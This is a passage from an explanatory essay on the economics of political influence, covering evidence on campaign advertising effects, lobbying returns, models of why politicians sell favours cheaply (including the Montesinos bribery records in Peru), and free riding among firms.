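Later experiments found even smaller effects. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments on canvassing, calls, mail and advertising. Their best estimate of the average effect on whom people vote for in a general election was zero. Persuasion worked early in a campaign, but the effect had faded by election day. It also worked when a candidate held unusually unpopular views and the campaign made a great effort to find the voters who objected to them.

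Several researchers have since argued that the effect is small but not zero. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments with 2016 presidential advertisements and found that seeing one moved voting intentions by about 0.7 percentage points, though this estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. John Sides, Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw (2022) compared neighbouring areas that received different amounts of television advertising from 2000 to 2018. Advertising moved more votes in races for Congress and governor than in presidential races, probably because voters know less about the candidates.

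Recent studies have not settled the dispute. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Broockman, Coppock and colleagues published an analysis of 146 experiments that campaigns had run on their own ads. Some ads worked clearly better than others, but nobody could reliably predict which, so a campaign that tests its ads first gets more from the same budget. In 2025 Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues reported an experiment with more than 60,000 Facebook and Instagram users, in which they removed political ads from the feeds of a randomly chosen group for the last six weeks before the 2020 election. They detected no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. This leaves open whether a whole campaign's advertising matters, because the users without ads in their feeds still saw television and talked to people who had seen the ads.

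All of this is consistent with returns falling as spending rises. If each doubling of a candidate's advertising adds half a point to the vote, going from $10 million to $20 million costs $10 million for half a point, and going from $100 million to $200 million costs ten times as much for the same gain. On the same assumption, another $10 million on top of the $169 million that outside groups spent for Mike Rogers in Michigan would have added about 0.04 points. Donors get much more for their money by giving to a little-known House candidate than to a famous race, but large donors mostly give to famous races.

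Republicans spent more on advertising than Democrats in the 2026 midterms and lost both chambers of Congress. Nearly all the candidates Elon Musk heavily backed also lost. These losses alone don't show that the money was useless.

One election can't show that. The president's party has lost House seats in all but two midterms since the Second World War, so Republicans were likely to lose seats whatever they spent, and they might have lost more with less money. Parties also send money to the seats they are afraid of losing, which makes spending look harmful. And a national swing moves most of the 435 House races together, so they are not independent tests.

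When the party that spends more loses control of Congress, its defeat is weak evidence about whether money matters. As a rough calculation, control of Congress can be treated as a single contest in which one party buys 55 per cent of the advertising and r measures how strongly spending affects the odds of winning. If r were 1, so that money mattered a great deal, the bigger spender would still lose 45 per cent of the time. If r were 0.02 and money hardly mattered, it would lose 49.9 per cent of the time, only 1.1 times as often. The better-funded House candidate wins about nine races in ten in a normal year, but this also proves little, because donors like to back winners.

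### Where money may work better

The evidence above comes mostly from decisions that researchers can observe, and skilled lobbyists may prefer to work elsewhere. Of Kang's 538 energy policies, 387 never reached the floor of either chamber, so no study of floor votes could include them. A clause in a long bill can escape the notice of voters and sometimes of opponents. Changing one word in committee for a donor is also less risky for a legislator than voting against the party.

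Some of the largest measured returns come from provisions of this kind. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz (2009) studied a 2004 law that let American companies bring foreign profits home taxed at 5.25 per cent instead of 35. They calculated that firms that lobbied for it saved $220 in tax for every dollar they spent lobbying. Their estimate counts the whole saving as a result of lobbying, although Congress might have passed some version anyway. Companies that had not lobbied got the same rate.

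Small gifts may count for more in local politics, where a mayor can speed up a building permit without anyone outside the town noticing. *Returns to Political Contribution in Housing Markets* (Yu 2020), a preliminary paper, compares property developers who had donated about $1,000 to mayoral candidates who barely won with developers who had backed candidates who barely lost. The winners' donors sold 12 per cent more newly built homes. Assuming annual sales of $5 million and a 10 per cent profit margin, that is $60,000 of extra profit for a developer.

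In *Hall of Mirrors*, Marianne Bertrand and colleagues (2021) found that non-profits with grants from a company were more likely to comment on the same proposed federal regulations as the company, and in similar language. When they did, the agency's explanation of its final rule resembled the company's comments more closely. Officials may therefore treat non-profits as independent of the companies that fund them. Similar wording does not show that the rule favoured the company, and the researchers did not measure what the companies gained.

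Opponents can sometimes stop a conspicuous law too. Companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the 2009 climate bill, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. Firms that expected to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than firms that expected to gain. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode, whose research the article describes, estimated that lobbying as a whole cut the bill's chance of passing by 13 percentage points, more than thirty times the largest effect in Kang's data. Few bills have that much money against them, and the estimate depends on how well share prices reveal which firms expected to gain or lose. The result is also consistent with Kang's finding that blocking a policy is easier than passing one. Blocked policies usually stay blocked. Of the 493 energy policies that failed in 2007–08, only two became law in the next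 four years, both after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

There is also evidence against the argument from obscurity. Kang's data include the policies that died in committee, and her estimated effects are tiny. Ansolabehere and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Hansen and Park of how the International Trade Administration, a federal agency, decided complaints about unfairly cheap imports. These decisions are among the most technical and least visible, yet an industry's total PAC contributions typically made no difference to its chances of a favorable decision.

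The hardest claim to test is that industries keep some policies from being proposed at all. If legislators know that an industry would fight a tax, they may never draft it, and no bill, vote or lobbying report would record the industry's power. Kang acknowledges that her results apply only once a member has introduced a policy, and she warns that they do not show that a ban on lobbying would leave policy unchanged. An industry could have great influence of this kind on a small budget, because the threat of spending would deter legislators. But an extra dollar would add to that threat only if legislators would otherwise have doubted it.

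### Average and marginal returns

Kang's estimates allow a rough calculation of the difference between a lobby's average and marginal returns. In her model, the effect of a coalition's spending is proportional to the amount spent to the power of 0.29, so doubling the budget increases the effect by only 22 per cent. The table applies this to an invented coalition that would gain $800 million from defeating a policy and whose most profitable budget is $300,000.

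| Lobbying budget | Change in the policy's chances (percentage points) | Expected gain | Average gain per dollar | Gain from the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.09 | $750,000 | $7.50 | $2.18 |
| $300,000 | 0.13 | $1.03 million | $3.45 | $1.00 |
| $600,000 | 0.16 | $1.26 million | $2.11 | $0.61 |
| $3 million | 0.25 | $2.02 million | $0.67 | $0.19 |

With a budget of $300,000, each dollar brings back $3.45 on average. If the coalition also has $300,000 in startup costs, such as research and surveys, its net return is about 145 per cent, which is within Kang's range. Doubling the budget would cost another $300,000 and bring in only $230,000 more. With a budget of $3 million, the coalition would lose money even on average.

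The coalition has $800 million at stake, or $2,667 for every dollar it spends, a ratio like those that make the Tullock paradox striking. But its lobbying is worth only about $1 million to it, and its budget is already as large as it should be.

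## Why might politicians sell favours for far less than they are worth?

Kang's coalitions spend little because another dollar would change almost nothing. But spending could also be low because money buys policy quite reliably and politicians charge very little for it. A company that can get a $100 million favour for $50,000 has no reason to offer more.

Some politicians have sold favours cheaply. Rasmusen and Ramseyer (1994) collected examples in *Cheap Bribes and the Corruption Ban*. Mario Biaggi, a congressman from New York, used his influence to save an enormous Brooklyn dockyard from bankruptcy and received three Florida holidays worth $3,000. In the 1790s, members of the Georgia legislature sold 35 million acres of state land for $500,000, far below its market value, in return for bribes of about $1,000 each. All but two of the legislators involved lost their seats at the next election.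 These cases are weak evidence of the usual price, because careless or desperate sellers may be the most likely to get caught.

Scruples do not explain the low price of political favours. If many legislators refuse to sell, buyers have to compete for the few who will, and the price should go up.

### The seller's minimum price

A politician who grants a favour may lose the votes of people it harms, so she should not sell it for less than those votes are worth to her. *Protection For Sale* (Grossman and Helpman, working paper 1992, journal article 1994) derives a minimum price from a model of tariffs in which lobbies bid for protection from imports and the government cares about both the contributions it collects and the welfare of voters as a whole.

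Suppose a quota on an imported crop raises domestic growers' income by $100 million and costs buyers $104 million. Growers are voters too, so voters' total welfare falls by only $4 million. The $100 million is the rectangle in Tullock's 1967 article, and the $4 million is Harberger's triangle. If the growers are the only organised group, their contributions have to compensate the government for only that $4 million, multiplied by the weight it gives to a dollar of public welfare compared with a dollar of contributions.

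| Weight on a dollar of public welfare | Lowest price for the quota | Price as a share of the growers' gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $400,000 | 0.4% |
| 1 | $4 million | 4% |
| 10 | $40 million | 40% |
| 49 | $196 million | 196%, so no sale |

At a weight of 1, the growers pay $4 million for a favour worth $100 million, even though their money decides the outcome.

The growers would have to pay much more if they faced organised opposition. Suppose food manufacturers bear $60 million of the buyers' losses and form their own lobby. They would pay up to $60 million to stop the quota, so the growers would have to offer $64 million at a weight of 1, sixteen times what they paid when nobody opposed them. The growers' low payment also depends on the model's assumption that lobbies make the offers. Song (2008) calls this assumption unrealistic in a critique also titled *Protection for Sale*. A government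 that could name its own price would ask for nearly the full $100 million.

Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, tested the model on American data. They inferred the weights the government gave to welfare and contributions from the quotas and other non-tariff barriers that protected each manufacturing industry in 1983. They estimated a weight of about 0.98 on welfare and 0.02 on contributions, or 49 to 1, with a plausible range from about 32 to 1 to 99 to 1. Their 1997 working paper had put the ratio between 50 and 88 to 1. They could still reject the idea that the government ignored contributions altogether.

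On this estimate, politicians charge so much that the quota would cost the growers more than they gain from it. The growers would do best to buy a smaller quota that raised the price about a quarter as much. Their gain would fall in proportion, to about $25 million. The net harm would fall with the square of the price increase, to about $260,000, because the triangle shrinks in both height and width. Multiplying that harm by 49 gives a payment to politicians of nearly $13 million, about half of the growers' gain.

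If the growers can choose the size of the quota, they pay half of what it is worth to them however much weight the government gives to welfare, because a government that cares less about welfare sells a larger quota. The very low prices at the top of the table are possible only if something such as public attention stops the growers from asking for a larger quota. The model therefore explains low prices only when the size of the favour is fixed.

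The estimated weight fits the sugar industry's actual contributions badly. Around 1990 the sugar programme transferred about $1.1 billion a year from consumers to the industry. If its net harm was 1 per cent of that, or $11 million, politicians who valued public welfare 49 times as much as contributions would have required at least about $540 million a year to support it. In 2018 the industry gave House incumbents $5.2 million. Either politicians care far less about public welfare than Goldberg and Maggi estimated, or sugar growers get their programme mainly by some other means, such as votes in cane and beet districts.

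The estimate itself is open to doubt because it treats low trade barriers as a sign that contributions hardly matter, and barriers may be low for other reasons. Gawande, Pinto and Pinto (2025), in *Heterogeneous Districts, Interests, and Trade Policy*, studied American trade barriers in 2002 by congressional district and concluded that exporters, who want access to foreign markets, had enough influence in Congress to hold protectionist industries back. If so, tariffs were low because exporters prevailed over those industries, and the low tariffs are little evidence of how much it costs to buy a politician's support.

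The test may also be too easy to pass. In *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?*, Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2006) simulated a government that sells nothing but protects organised industries when imports surge, and the standard method still produced results that seemed to support the model. *Selling 'Protection for Sale'* describes the wider theory as dramatically inconsistent with reality. These criticisms don't show that politicians sell favours cheaply, but they do make the 49 to 1 estimate weak evidence that politicians charge a high price.

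### Bills that pass for nothing

Grossman and Helpman treat the government as a single seller, which receives at least enough to make up for what it loses by granting a favour. Rasmusen and Ramseyer show that a legislature may accept bribes too small to cover its losses. They use "bribe" to mean any payment for a specific favour, legal or illegal.

In one example, a law is worth 14 to a lobbyist and needs three votes from five legislators to pass. If it passes, voters blame the whole legislature, so each legislator loses 10 however he voted, and the five lose 50 in total. If it fails, each legislator who voted for it loses 5, because voters notice that he backed it. An autocrat who would lose 50 himself by passing the law would refuse to sell it, since it is worth only 14 to the lobbyist. He would sell a law worth 80, for between 50 and 80.

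The legislature behaves differently, because each member's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do:

- If he expects everyone else to vote no, the bill will fail, and a yes vote costs him 5. He wants at least 5 for it. Three such bribes cost 15, which is more than the law is worth to the lobbyist, so the bill fails.
- If he expects everyone else to vote yes, the bill will pass and he will lose 10 whatever he does. His own vote costs him nothing extra, so he will vote yes for a trivial sum. The lobbyist has no reason to offer more, and the bill passes at a bribe of practically zero.

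Both outcomes are Nash equilibria. The lobbyist should therefore spend his money on persuading legislators that the bill is going to pass.

A law worth 80 to the lobbyist also passes for almost nothing, and in this case failure is not an equilibrium. The legislators know he could afford to pay three of them 5 each, so they expect the bill to pass, and he doesn't have to pay them. He values this law nearly six times as much as the one worth 14, but the price is no higher.

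The example leaves out the pivotal legislator. If exactly two of the others vote yes, the third yes vote passes the bill, and the legislator who casts it loses 10 instead of 5. The lobbyist would then need 30 to be sure of three votes. It would still be worth paying that for a law worth 80 but not for one worth 14, so both results stand. However, failure becomes possible again for a law worth between 15 and 30.

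Rasmusen and Ramseyer find that legislators would do worse if they voted openly, one at a time. A lobbyist with 14 at stake can afford two bribes of 5, so he will pay the last two legislators if he needs both their votes. The legislator before them knows that refusing won't stop the bill, so he votes yes without a bribe. The same reasoning applies to each earlier legislator, so the bill passes for certain without the lobbyist paying anyone. If a pivotal vote costs 10, the first legislator can hold out for 10, but the other four still get nothing.

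The model depends on voters punishing legislators as a group, which is partly realistic. In 1974, after the Watergate scandal, Republicans lost 48 House seats, and few of the defeated members had anything to do with the break-in. Voters also have trouble judging individuals by their votes, because party leaders let members from competitive districts vote no on an unpopular bill once it has enough support to pass.

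Bribes are larger where voters do blame individual legislators, but each bribe has to cover only what a legislator loses by personally voting for the law. Suppose each of five legislators loses 5 if the law passes and another 1 if he voted for it. A lobbyist can get it passed by paying them 1 each, or 5 in total, while they lose 30 between them. Rasmusen and Ramseyer predict larger bribes where voters are better informed, because voting for the law then hurts a legislator more. They predict smaller bribes in larger legislatures, where members find it harder to agree on a common price.

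Legislators can raise the price of favours by letting a party leader sell on behalf of everyone, or by letting each committee control one kind of law. By one estimate, members of Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party, which had disciplined factions, received $2.5 billion between 1966 and 1975. But a strong leader can just as easily get members to refuse payments, so stronger parties may lead to either larger payments or fewer.

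American parties are more disciplined than they were in the 1990s, and spending on lobbying has stayed at about the same share of GDP. That does not suggest that legislators are charging more for favours, but that money goes to lobbyists, and only contributions reach politicians.

An official who alone controls a favour has no colleagues to undercut him, but he may still sell it cheaply because each extra round of haggling could expose him. He has more to lose than the lobbyist because he needs a reputation for honesty. In Abscam, an FBI sting operation around 1980, Congressman Thompson told the supposed lobbyist in the morning that he was not looking for money, then came back in the evening for a briefcase containing $50,000.

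Rasmusen and Ramseyer give the federal judge Martin Manton as a counterexample to the pattern of small bribes. In the 1930s he asked a lawyer for American Tobacco for a $250,000 loan while hearing a case about $10 million in executive bonuses. The loan was large for a bribe, but it was still only 2.5 per cent of the sum in dispute.

### Pivotal votes, rival sellers and threats

Rasmusen and Ramseyer's lobbyist needs legislators to believe that the bill will pass. Ernesto Dal Bó, in *Bribing Voters* (2007), describes an offer that works whatever they believe. Suppose again that each of five legislators loses 10 if a bill passes. The lobbyist promises each of them 11 for a yes vote that turns out to be pivotal, and one cent for a yes vote that does not. Each legislator then gains by voting yes, by 1 if the vote is pivotal and by a cent if it isn't. The bill passes five to none, and because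 no single vote was pivotal, the lobbyist owes only five cents in total.

Legislators have to believe the lobbyist's promise. If exactly three of them voted yes, all three votes would be pivotal, and he would owe 33. He would pay that if the law were worth 80 to him, but might not if it were worth 14. American law makes the offer harder to make, because it forbids paying for a vote and caps what a PAC may give. A capped contribution is unlikely to persuade a member to cast a vote that could lose her the seat. Legislators would have to understand the offer without anyone stating it, and most of the reward would have to come from super PAC spending.

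Competition among legislators may also keep the price of favours low. In *Lobbying and Legislative Bargaining* (2001), Elhanan Helpman and Torsten Persson combined lobbying with the bargaining by which a legislature divides a budget. Suppose a committee chair has $90 million to divide among three districts and needs one vote besides her own. If one of the other members asks for $30 million for his district, the other can offer his vote for $29 million, and the two can keep undercutting each other. Local interest groups encourage this, because they would rather their district get a small share than be left out. In the paper's model of a congress, the chair's district gets most of the money, and contributions are very small even though lobbying markedly affects how the budget is divided.

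An interest group can also get its way by threatening to help a politician's opponent. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan, 2013) models groups that make such threats as well as promises. Suppose a group offers an incumbent $2,000 if she supports it and will otherwise give her opponent $10,000. Agreeing is worth about $12,000 to her but costs the group only $2,000. A threat that works costs nothing and appears in no record, so published contributions could be a small part of the money that influences her.

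Chamon and Kaplan found support for the model in House elections from 1984 to 1990. As it predicts, interest groups gave to only one side of a race, and narrow interests gave mainly to candidates who were going to win easily. But a group that wanted access to the eventual winner would also give to safe incumbents, so this evidence does not show whether threats or the pursuit of access explains the donations.

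Threats also have to be credible. Spending $10,000 to punish an incumbent after she has voted the wrong way doesn't change her vote, so it makes sense only for a group that expects to deal with many other legislators later. Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies, spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's 2024 Senate primary, which could also warn politicians elsewhere. Groups that rely on threats must therefore carry some of them out, and that spending does appear in the records. Threats of this size were also harder to make in 2000. Individuals and PACs could already spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, but a group that urged people to vote against a candidate could not yet collect unlimited sums from companies and rich donors.

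### Why buyers offer less

A favour may also be worth less to the buyer than it seems, because the law may not last or the politician may not deliver what she sells. Rasmusen and Ramseyer deliberately assume away both risks.

A buyer can't be certain that a favour will last or that the politician won't demand more money later. William Landes and Richard Posner pointed out in 1975 that a law is worth more to an interest group the longer it lasts, and saw independent courts as one way to protect the original bargain from later legislatures. Fred McChesney described in 1987 how politicians can collect money by threatening to pass a harmful law and then not passing it. A firm that pays to stop a tax has no guarantee that the same politician won't propose it again next year.

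Fred Smith, the founder of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the same complaint in *Public Choice and Political Advocacy* (2013). He repeats a remark by the economist Rick Stroup that politicians can at best be rented. A war or a scandal can also destroy years of work, and a group that wins a privilege has to keep spending to defend it.

The risks of repeal and broken promises can greatly reduce what a favour is worth to a buyer. A subsidy of $10 million a year for ever is worth $100 million today if the buyer discounts future income at 10 per cent a year. If Congress has a one-in-five chance of repealing it each year, its value falls to about $27 million. If the politician also breaks her promise half the time, the most a firm should pay is about $13 million, so $1 million would still be a bargain. Repeal alone would reduce the subsidy's value to $1 million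 only if the chance of repeal were 90 per cent a year, and the sugar programme has survived for decades.

Tullock argued that favours are also worth less to those who get them because politicians have to hide them from voters in wasteful forms. Hillman and Long retell his example of bus drivers on routes that hardly anyone uses. Cancelling the buses and paying the drivers extra would be cheaper, but voters would notice. Suppose such a route costs $1 million a year and the drivers earn $150,000 a year more than they could elsewhere. Their union should pay at most $150,000 a year to keep it, so comparing its spending with the public cost makes that spending look nearly seven times too small.

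This is a good reason to distrust ratios that compare political spending with public budgets, but it does not explain cases in which researchers measured the winner's own gain. Under the 2004 law on foreign profits, for example, companies saved $220 in tax for every dollar they spent on lobbying.

### What Montesinos paid in Peru

Researchers rarely know how much politicians are paid in bribes, because both sides hide it. Peru is an exception. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s, bribed judges, opposition politicians and the owners of television channels. He kept detailed records and filmed many of the meetings. John McMillan and Pablo Zoido used this material in *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004) to compare the bribes.

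Politicians and judges in Peru could be bribed cheaply. Alberto Kouri, an opposition congressman, was filmed taking $15,000 in cash to join the government's side. A television owner received about a hundred times as much as a judge or a politician, and the bribe for one channel was five times the total for all the opposition politicians.

Montesinos paid politicians less than television owners, and the difference had more to do with bargaining position than with honesty. Fujimori's party won 52 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, so Montesinos needed nine more for a majority. He could choose from 68 opposition members and replace anyone who asked too much with a colleague. He could not replace a television channel in the same way, because a single channel could broadcast the truth even if all the others stayed silent. Each owner could therefore demand a high price.

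The bribes Montesinos paid legislators fit the theories of weak sellers fairly well. Members of a legislature undercut each other, as in Helpman and Persson's model. But Montesinos paid Kouri $15,000 rather than a few cents. A member who changes sides in public attracts blame that his colleagues do not share, and the bribe has to compensate him for it.

Montesinos also solved the enforcement problem better than a lobbyist could. He paid by the month, so he could stop if someone broke a promise, and releasing the films would have ruined the people in them. In September 2000 a small cable channel that he had not bought broadcast the Kouri film, which ruined him, and Fujimori's government fell within about two months.

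The bribes Vladimiro Montesinos paid in Peru are a poor guide to prices in Washington. He was the only buyer, and he controlled the secret police, so people who refused his money had reason to be afraid. Some of the low prices probably reflect fear more than competition among sellers.

### Would cheap favours draw in more buyers?

The main objection to the idea that politicians sell favours cheaply is that more companies would be buying them. In a reply to Smith, Ansolabehere describes two extreme cases. In one, many politicians compete for the support of a single firm, which gets large favours for very little. If this were common, he argues, every large company would be in politics, and many are not. In the other, many firms need the same politician, who can extort large sums with little more than a threat. If this were common, every company would have to pay, and would pay much more than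 it does now. He concludes that politics has plenty of buyers and sellers and offers an ordinary rate of return.

Ansolabehere expects bargains to disappear because new buyers bid up the price, but this doesn't always happen in the models. In Rasmusen and Ramseyer's model, the price does not depend on how much anyone wants the law, so it would stay low however many lobbyists arrived. In Grossman and Helpman's model, new buyers raise the price only if their aims conflict with what existing buyers want, so a shipping firm that wants a tax credit doesn't make a sugar quota more expensive. A company that has already bought its favour also has no reason to spend more, so low prices are consistent with each firm spending little.

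If legislators sold favours for so little that price did not limit buying, there should be far more favours. Any company without a tax credit would buy one, and so would its competitors. Yet most of the energy policies in Kang's data never reached the floor of either chamber, and most of the issues that Baumgartner and his co-authors followed ended with no change in policy.

Rasmusen and Ramseyer suggest that legislators usually coordinate on refusing bribes. Party leaders and committee chairs stop most bills, and legislators ban bribery because open sales would leave them worse off. But then a lobbyist has to win over the leaders and chairs, who do not have to undercut each other, so their price should be high. Ansolabehere reports that a firm with business before a committee values a member of that committee only about three times as much as a typical member of Congress, which is a modest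 premium for the people who decide whether a bill gets a vote.

A cheap sale is most plausible when the favour is narrow, has a fixed size, passes inside a larger bill and has no organised opponents. Sugar protection comes closest, although it hurts some companies that could organise against it. The estimate by Grier and colleagues implies a price of roughly $28,000 per House vote, at which reformers could have won cheaply in 2013. Entering politics has other costs, which may have kept some buyers out, but the three largest candy companies already gave money to House incumbents. They buy large amounts of sugar, and the reform would have lowered its price. Either they overlooked one of the best investments available to them, or the votes were not for sale at that price.

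## How far do free riding and the cost of entry explain the gap?

The candy companies may also have held back because cheaper sugar would have helped every business that buys it, including those that made no political contributions, so each company could hope that others would pay. This problem, known as free riding, is the central subject of *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) by the American economist Mancur Olson. He argued that people who share an interest often fail to act on it because each of them benefits whether or not they help. The problem gets worse as a group grows, since each member's share of the gain shrinks and organising costs more. Large groups can overcome it by offering what Olson called selective incentives, which are benefits, such as cheap insurance, that go only to members who pay.

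Tullock also used free riding to explain why political spending is so small. As Hillman and Long retell his argument, interest groups in rich democracies mostly seek policies that help everyone in the group, such as a tariff or a road to a town, so each member has a reason to let the others pay.

### A contest between groups

Katz, Nitzan and Rosenberg added free riding to Tullock's contest model in 1990. Leininger describes their version in *Contests over Public Goods* (2002). Two towns compete for public money to clean up pollution. Every resident of the winning town benefits, and each resident decides alone how much to spend. A town's chance of winning is its share of total spending, so r is 1.

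Write X for the first town's spending, Y for the second's, and V for what one resident would gain. One more dollar from anybody in the first town raises its chance by Y/(X + Y)². Residents stop adding money when that increase is worth exactly a dollar to one of them:

V × Y / (X + Y)² = 1

The condition does not depend on the number of residents. If people in both towns value the clean-up equally, each town spends V/4, the same as a single bidder with V at stake. A town of 10,000 spends no more than a town of 100, because existing residents cut their payments by exactly what a newcomer adds.

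An industry seeking a tax break differs from a town in that its total gain is fixed, so more firms means less for each. Suppose two industries are on opposite sides of a bill, with $1 billion at stake for each. If each industry acted as one bidder, it would spend $250 million. If 100 equal firms share each industry's stake, one firm has only $10 million to gain, so each industry spends a quarter of that, $2.5 million, or $25,000 per firm. *Public Goods, Rent Dissipation, and Candidate Competition* shows more generally that total spending on a shared rent is less than the average stake of one contender.

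The table shows this example and three variations. The last column gives how much one more dollar from the first industry would be worth to that industry as a whole.

| How the industries are organised | Spending by each side | Total as a share of $1 billion | Industry's gain from the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both act as single bidders | $250 million | 50% | $1 |
| Free riding, largest firm has 20% of the stake | $50 million | 10% | $5 |
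| Free riding, 100 equal firms | $2.5 million | 0.5% | $100 |
| First industry acts as one, second has 100 equal firms | $9.8 million and $98,000 | 1% | $1 |

With 100 equal firms on each side, free riding alone can produce a gap as large as the one Tullock noticed, even though money has a strong effect on the outcome. Influence would be very cheap for anyone who could collect the whole gain. If the firms in one industry agreed to pay $475,000 each and the other side did not react, their chance of winning would rise from 50 to 95 per cent. The last row repeats the case of the chemical company and the water utility, because an industry that cannot organise behaves like a rival with a tiny stake.

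Rivalry between the firms makes cooperation even harder. In the 100-firm case, a firm that stops paying saves $25,000 and loses about $25,126 through the industry's lower chance of winning, so it is $126 worse off. But each of its competitors also loses $25,126 and saves nothing. A firm that cares about its position relative to its competitors would therefore stop paying. Leininger proves more generally that if people copy whoever does better than the others, no level of contribution is stable, because somebody who pays nothing always comes out ahead.

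Free riding is weaker under other assumptions. Hillman and Long point out that if each further unit of effort is a greater burden than the last, and the first is almost no burden, every member contributes and larger groups put in more effort, the opposite of what Olson expected. That may describe telephone calls by chief executives, who can easily spare ten minutes but not ten days. It doesn't describe money, since a firm's thousandth dollar costs as much as its first. *Contests with Endogenously Valued Prizes* finds that free riding is limited when members care about what else they can buy. A member who pays less because others pay more has money left over, and may spend part of it on the cause. This effect should be small for a company, which has no reason to lobby more because it has spare cash.

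### When one firm gains most

Firms in real industries are rarely equal. Hillman and Long note that when a dollar of political spending costs every firm a dollar, only the firm with the most to gain pays, so its share of the industry's gain determines how much the industry spends. If the leading firm in each of the example's two industries has 20 per cent of its industry's stake, total spending is 10 per cent of the prize. For spending to fall to 1 per cent, the largest firm on each side could have no more than 2 per cent of the stake. That might be true of house builders or restaurants, but not of aircraft makers or large banks.

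Free riding does not explain the candy companies' restraint well either. A company that bore 1 per cent of what the sugar programme costs consumers would have gained $30 million a year if the programme had been repealed. Even if competition had forced it to pass nine-tenths of the saving on to customers, it would have kept $3 million a year. Grier and colleagues estimate that $225,000 would have won the 2013 vote, and the company could have paid that by itself.

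Olson's argument explains much better why households stay silent. If the sugar programme costs a family $25 a year, no family will spend more than a few dollars fighting it, and no family has much more at stake than any other. The industry therefore faces weak opposition and can keep its own budget low.

Kang's study of energy lobbying offers a rough check on free riding among producers. She assumed that each coalition of firms spends until its last dollar returns a dollar to the coalition. If firms were free riding, that last dollar would return a dollar to the firm that spent it and much more to the others, so her method would greatly underestimate what the policies were worth. But her estimates came close to the budgets Congress had set for some of the policies. This suggests that free riding was not severe, though a policy's budget only approximates its value to an industry.

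### Alone or through a trade association

Olson's argument suggests that trade associations, the obvious way for an industry to organise, should be strongest where there are few firms. Bombardini and Trebbi (2011), in *Competition and Political Organization*, found the reverse. They used lobbying reports on trade policy from 1999 to 2001 to calculate how each industry's spending was split between individual firms and associations. Most industries relied heavily on one route. Firms lobbying alone accounted for more than nine-tenths of the spending in 40 to 55 per cent of industries, depending on the sample, and associations did in 15 to 20 per cent.

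Firms tended to lobby together in industries with many competitors and similar products, and alone in industries that a few firms dominated or whose products differed more. The size of the difference depends on the measure. In industries with the most distinctive products, the share of lobbying that firms did alone was 18 to 28 percentage points higher on a statistical scale that allows shares below zero and above 100 per cent. On the scale of actual shares, it was only 4 to 6 points higher, among industries where firms lobbied both alone and together.

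Bombardini and Trebbi explain this pattern by whether a tariff on its own product lets a firm raise its price. Suppose a maker of plain cotton shirts obtains a tariff on only the foreign shirts most like its own. If it raises its price, its customers will buy from another domestic maker, so the tariff is worth little. It needs a tariff on all shirts, which is what an association asks for. A firm with a distinctive product can raise its price without losing many customers, so it prefers a tariff of its own. The model still assumes that members of an association free ride on each other, but firms in competitive industries lobby together because lobbying alone would be worse for them.

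This evidence shows who does the lobbying but not whether the industry spends enough. Spending $50,000 through an association on behalf of 500 firms counts as complete cooperation, although the firms might have gained far more by spending $5 million. In an earlier working paper, Bombardini and Trebbi found that industries that lobby mainly through associations receive more protection from imports, but left open why.

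Earlier evidence on whether concentrated industries have more political influence has been described as ambiguous. The contributions for 2000 don't suggest that concentration has a large effect on spending. Dairy farming, which has many small producers, gave a larger share of the money at stake than defence contracting, which has a few very large firms. If only a 5 per cent margin on defence contracts counts as rent, the defence firms gave a slightly larger share than the dairy farmers. Two industries are too few to settle the question, but if free riding were the main reason for low spending, the defence firms should have given a much larger share.

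### Favours that only one firm can win

A better test is spending on favours that only one firm gets. A shipyard that wins a naval contract does not share it with the yards that lost, so nobody can free ride on its lobbying. Spending to win contracts should then be close to what the contest model predicts, which is a combined total of half the rent for two equal rivals when r is 1.

Defence firms fall far short of that. Even if their total political spending in 2000 was ten times their contributions, it came to about 2 per cent of the assumed rent. With two equal bidders for each contract, that implies an r of about 0.04, so a firm that doubled its spending would raise its chance of winning by only about 0.7 percentage points. The test is imperfect because some of the industry's lobbying is for a larger defence budget, from which all contractors gain. Federal purchasing rules may also leave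 less room for influence than a tariff or a tax clause does. Still, free riding can't explain why firms spend so little to win contracts that benefit only the winner.

The 2004 tax break on foreign profits supports the same conclusion. If lobbying for it had returned $220 per dollar spent, the largest companies involved would have had good reason to spend more lobbying for tax breaks of their own.

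### Why most companies stay out

Free riding can keep an industry's budget small, but it doesn't explain why so many large companies take no part in politics. Ansolabehere and colleagues found that 40 per cent of the Fortune 500 had no PAC in 2000, and even more companies don't lobby. *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra, 2013) followed 3,260 listed American companies from 1998 to 2006 and found that only 10 per cent lobbied at any time in that period. On average, the companies that lobbied had about four times the sales of those that did not.

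A company that lobbied in one year had a 92 per cent chance of lobbying the next, and 96 per cent of what companies spent on lobbying in a typical year came from those that had also lobbied the year before. But three-fifths of the companies that lobbied in two successive years reported a different set of issues in the second.

Kerr and colleagues explain this with a start-up cost. A company new to lobbying has to find lobbyists, teach them its business, learn the disclosure rules and work out which legislators matter. It pays this cost only once, so it can take up later issues cheaply. A company should therefore start only if the expected gain exceeds the start-up cost, counting the value of being ready for later issues. Companies may also get better at lobbying with practice. The median newcomer spent $74,000 in its first year and about $200,000 a year once established.

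The pattern could also arise without start-up costs, because a large, heavily regulated company has reasons to lobby every year. After controlling for size and other characteristics, Kerr and colleagues estimate that having lobbied last year raises the chance of lobbying this year by 65 percentage points. A different method gives an estimate of 44 points but tends to underestimate the effect.

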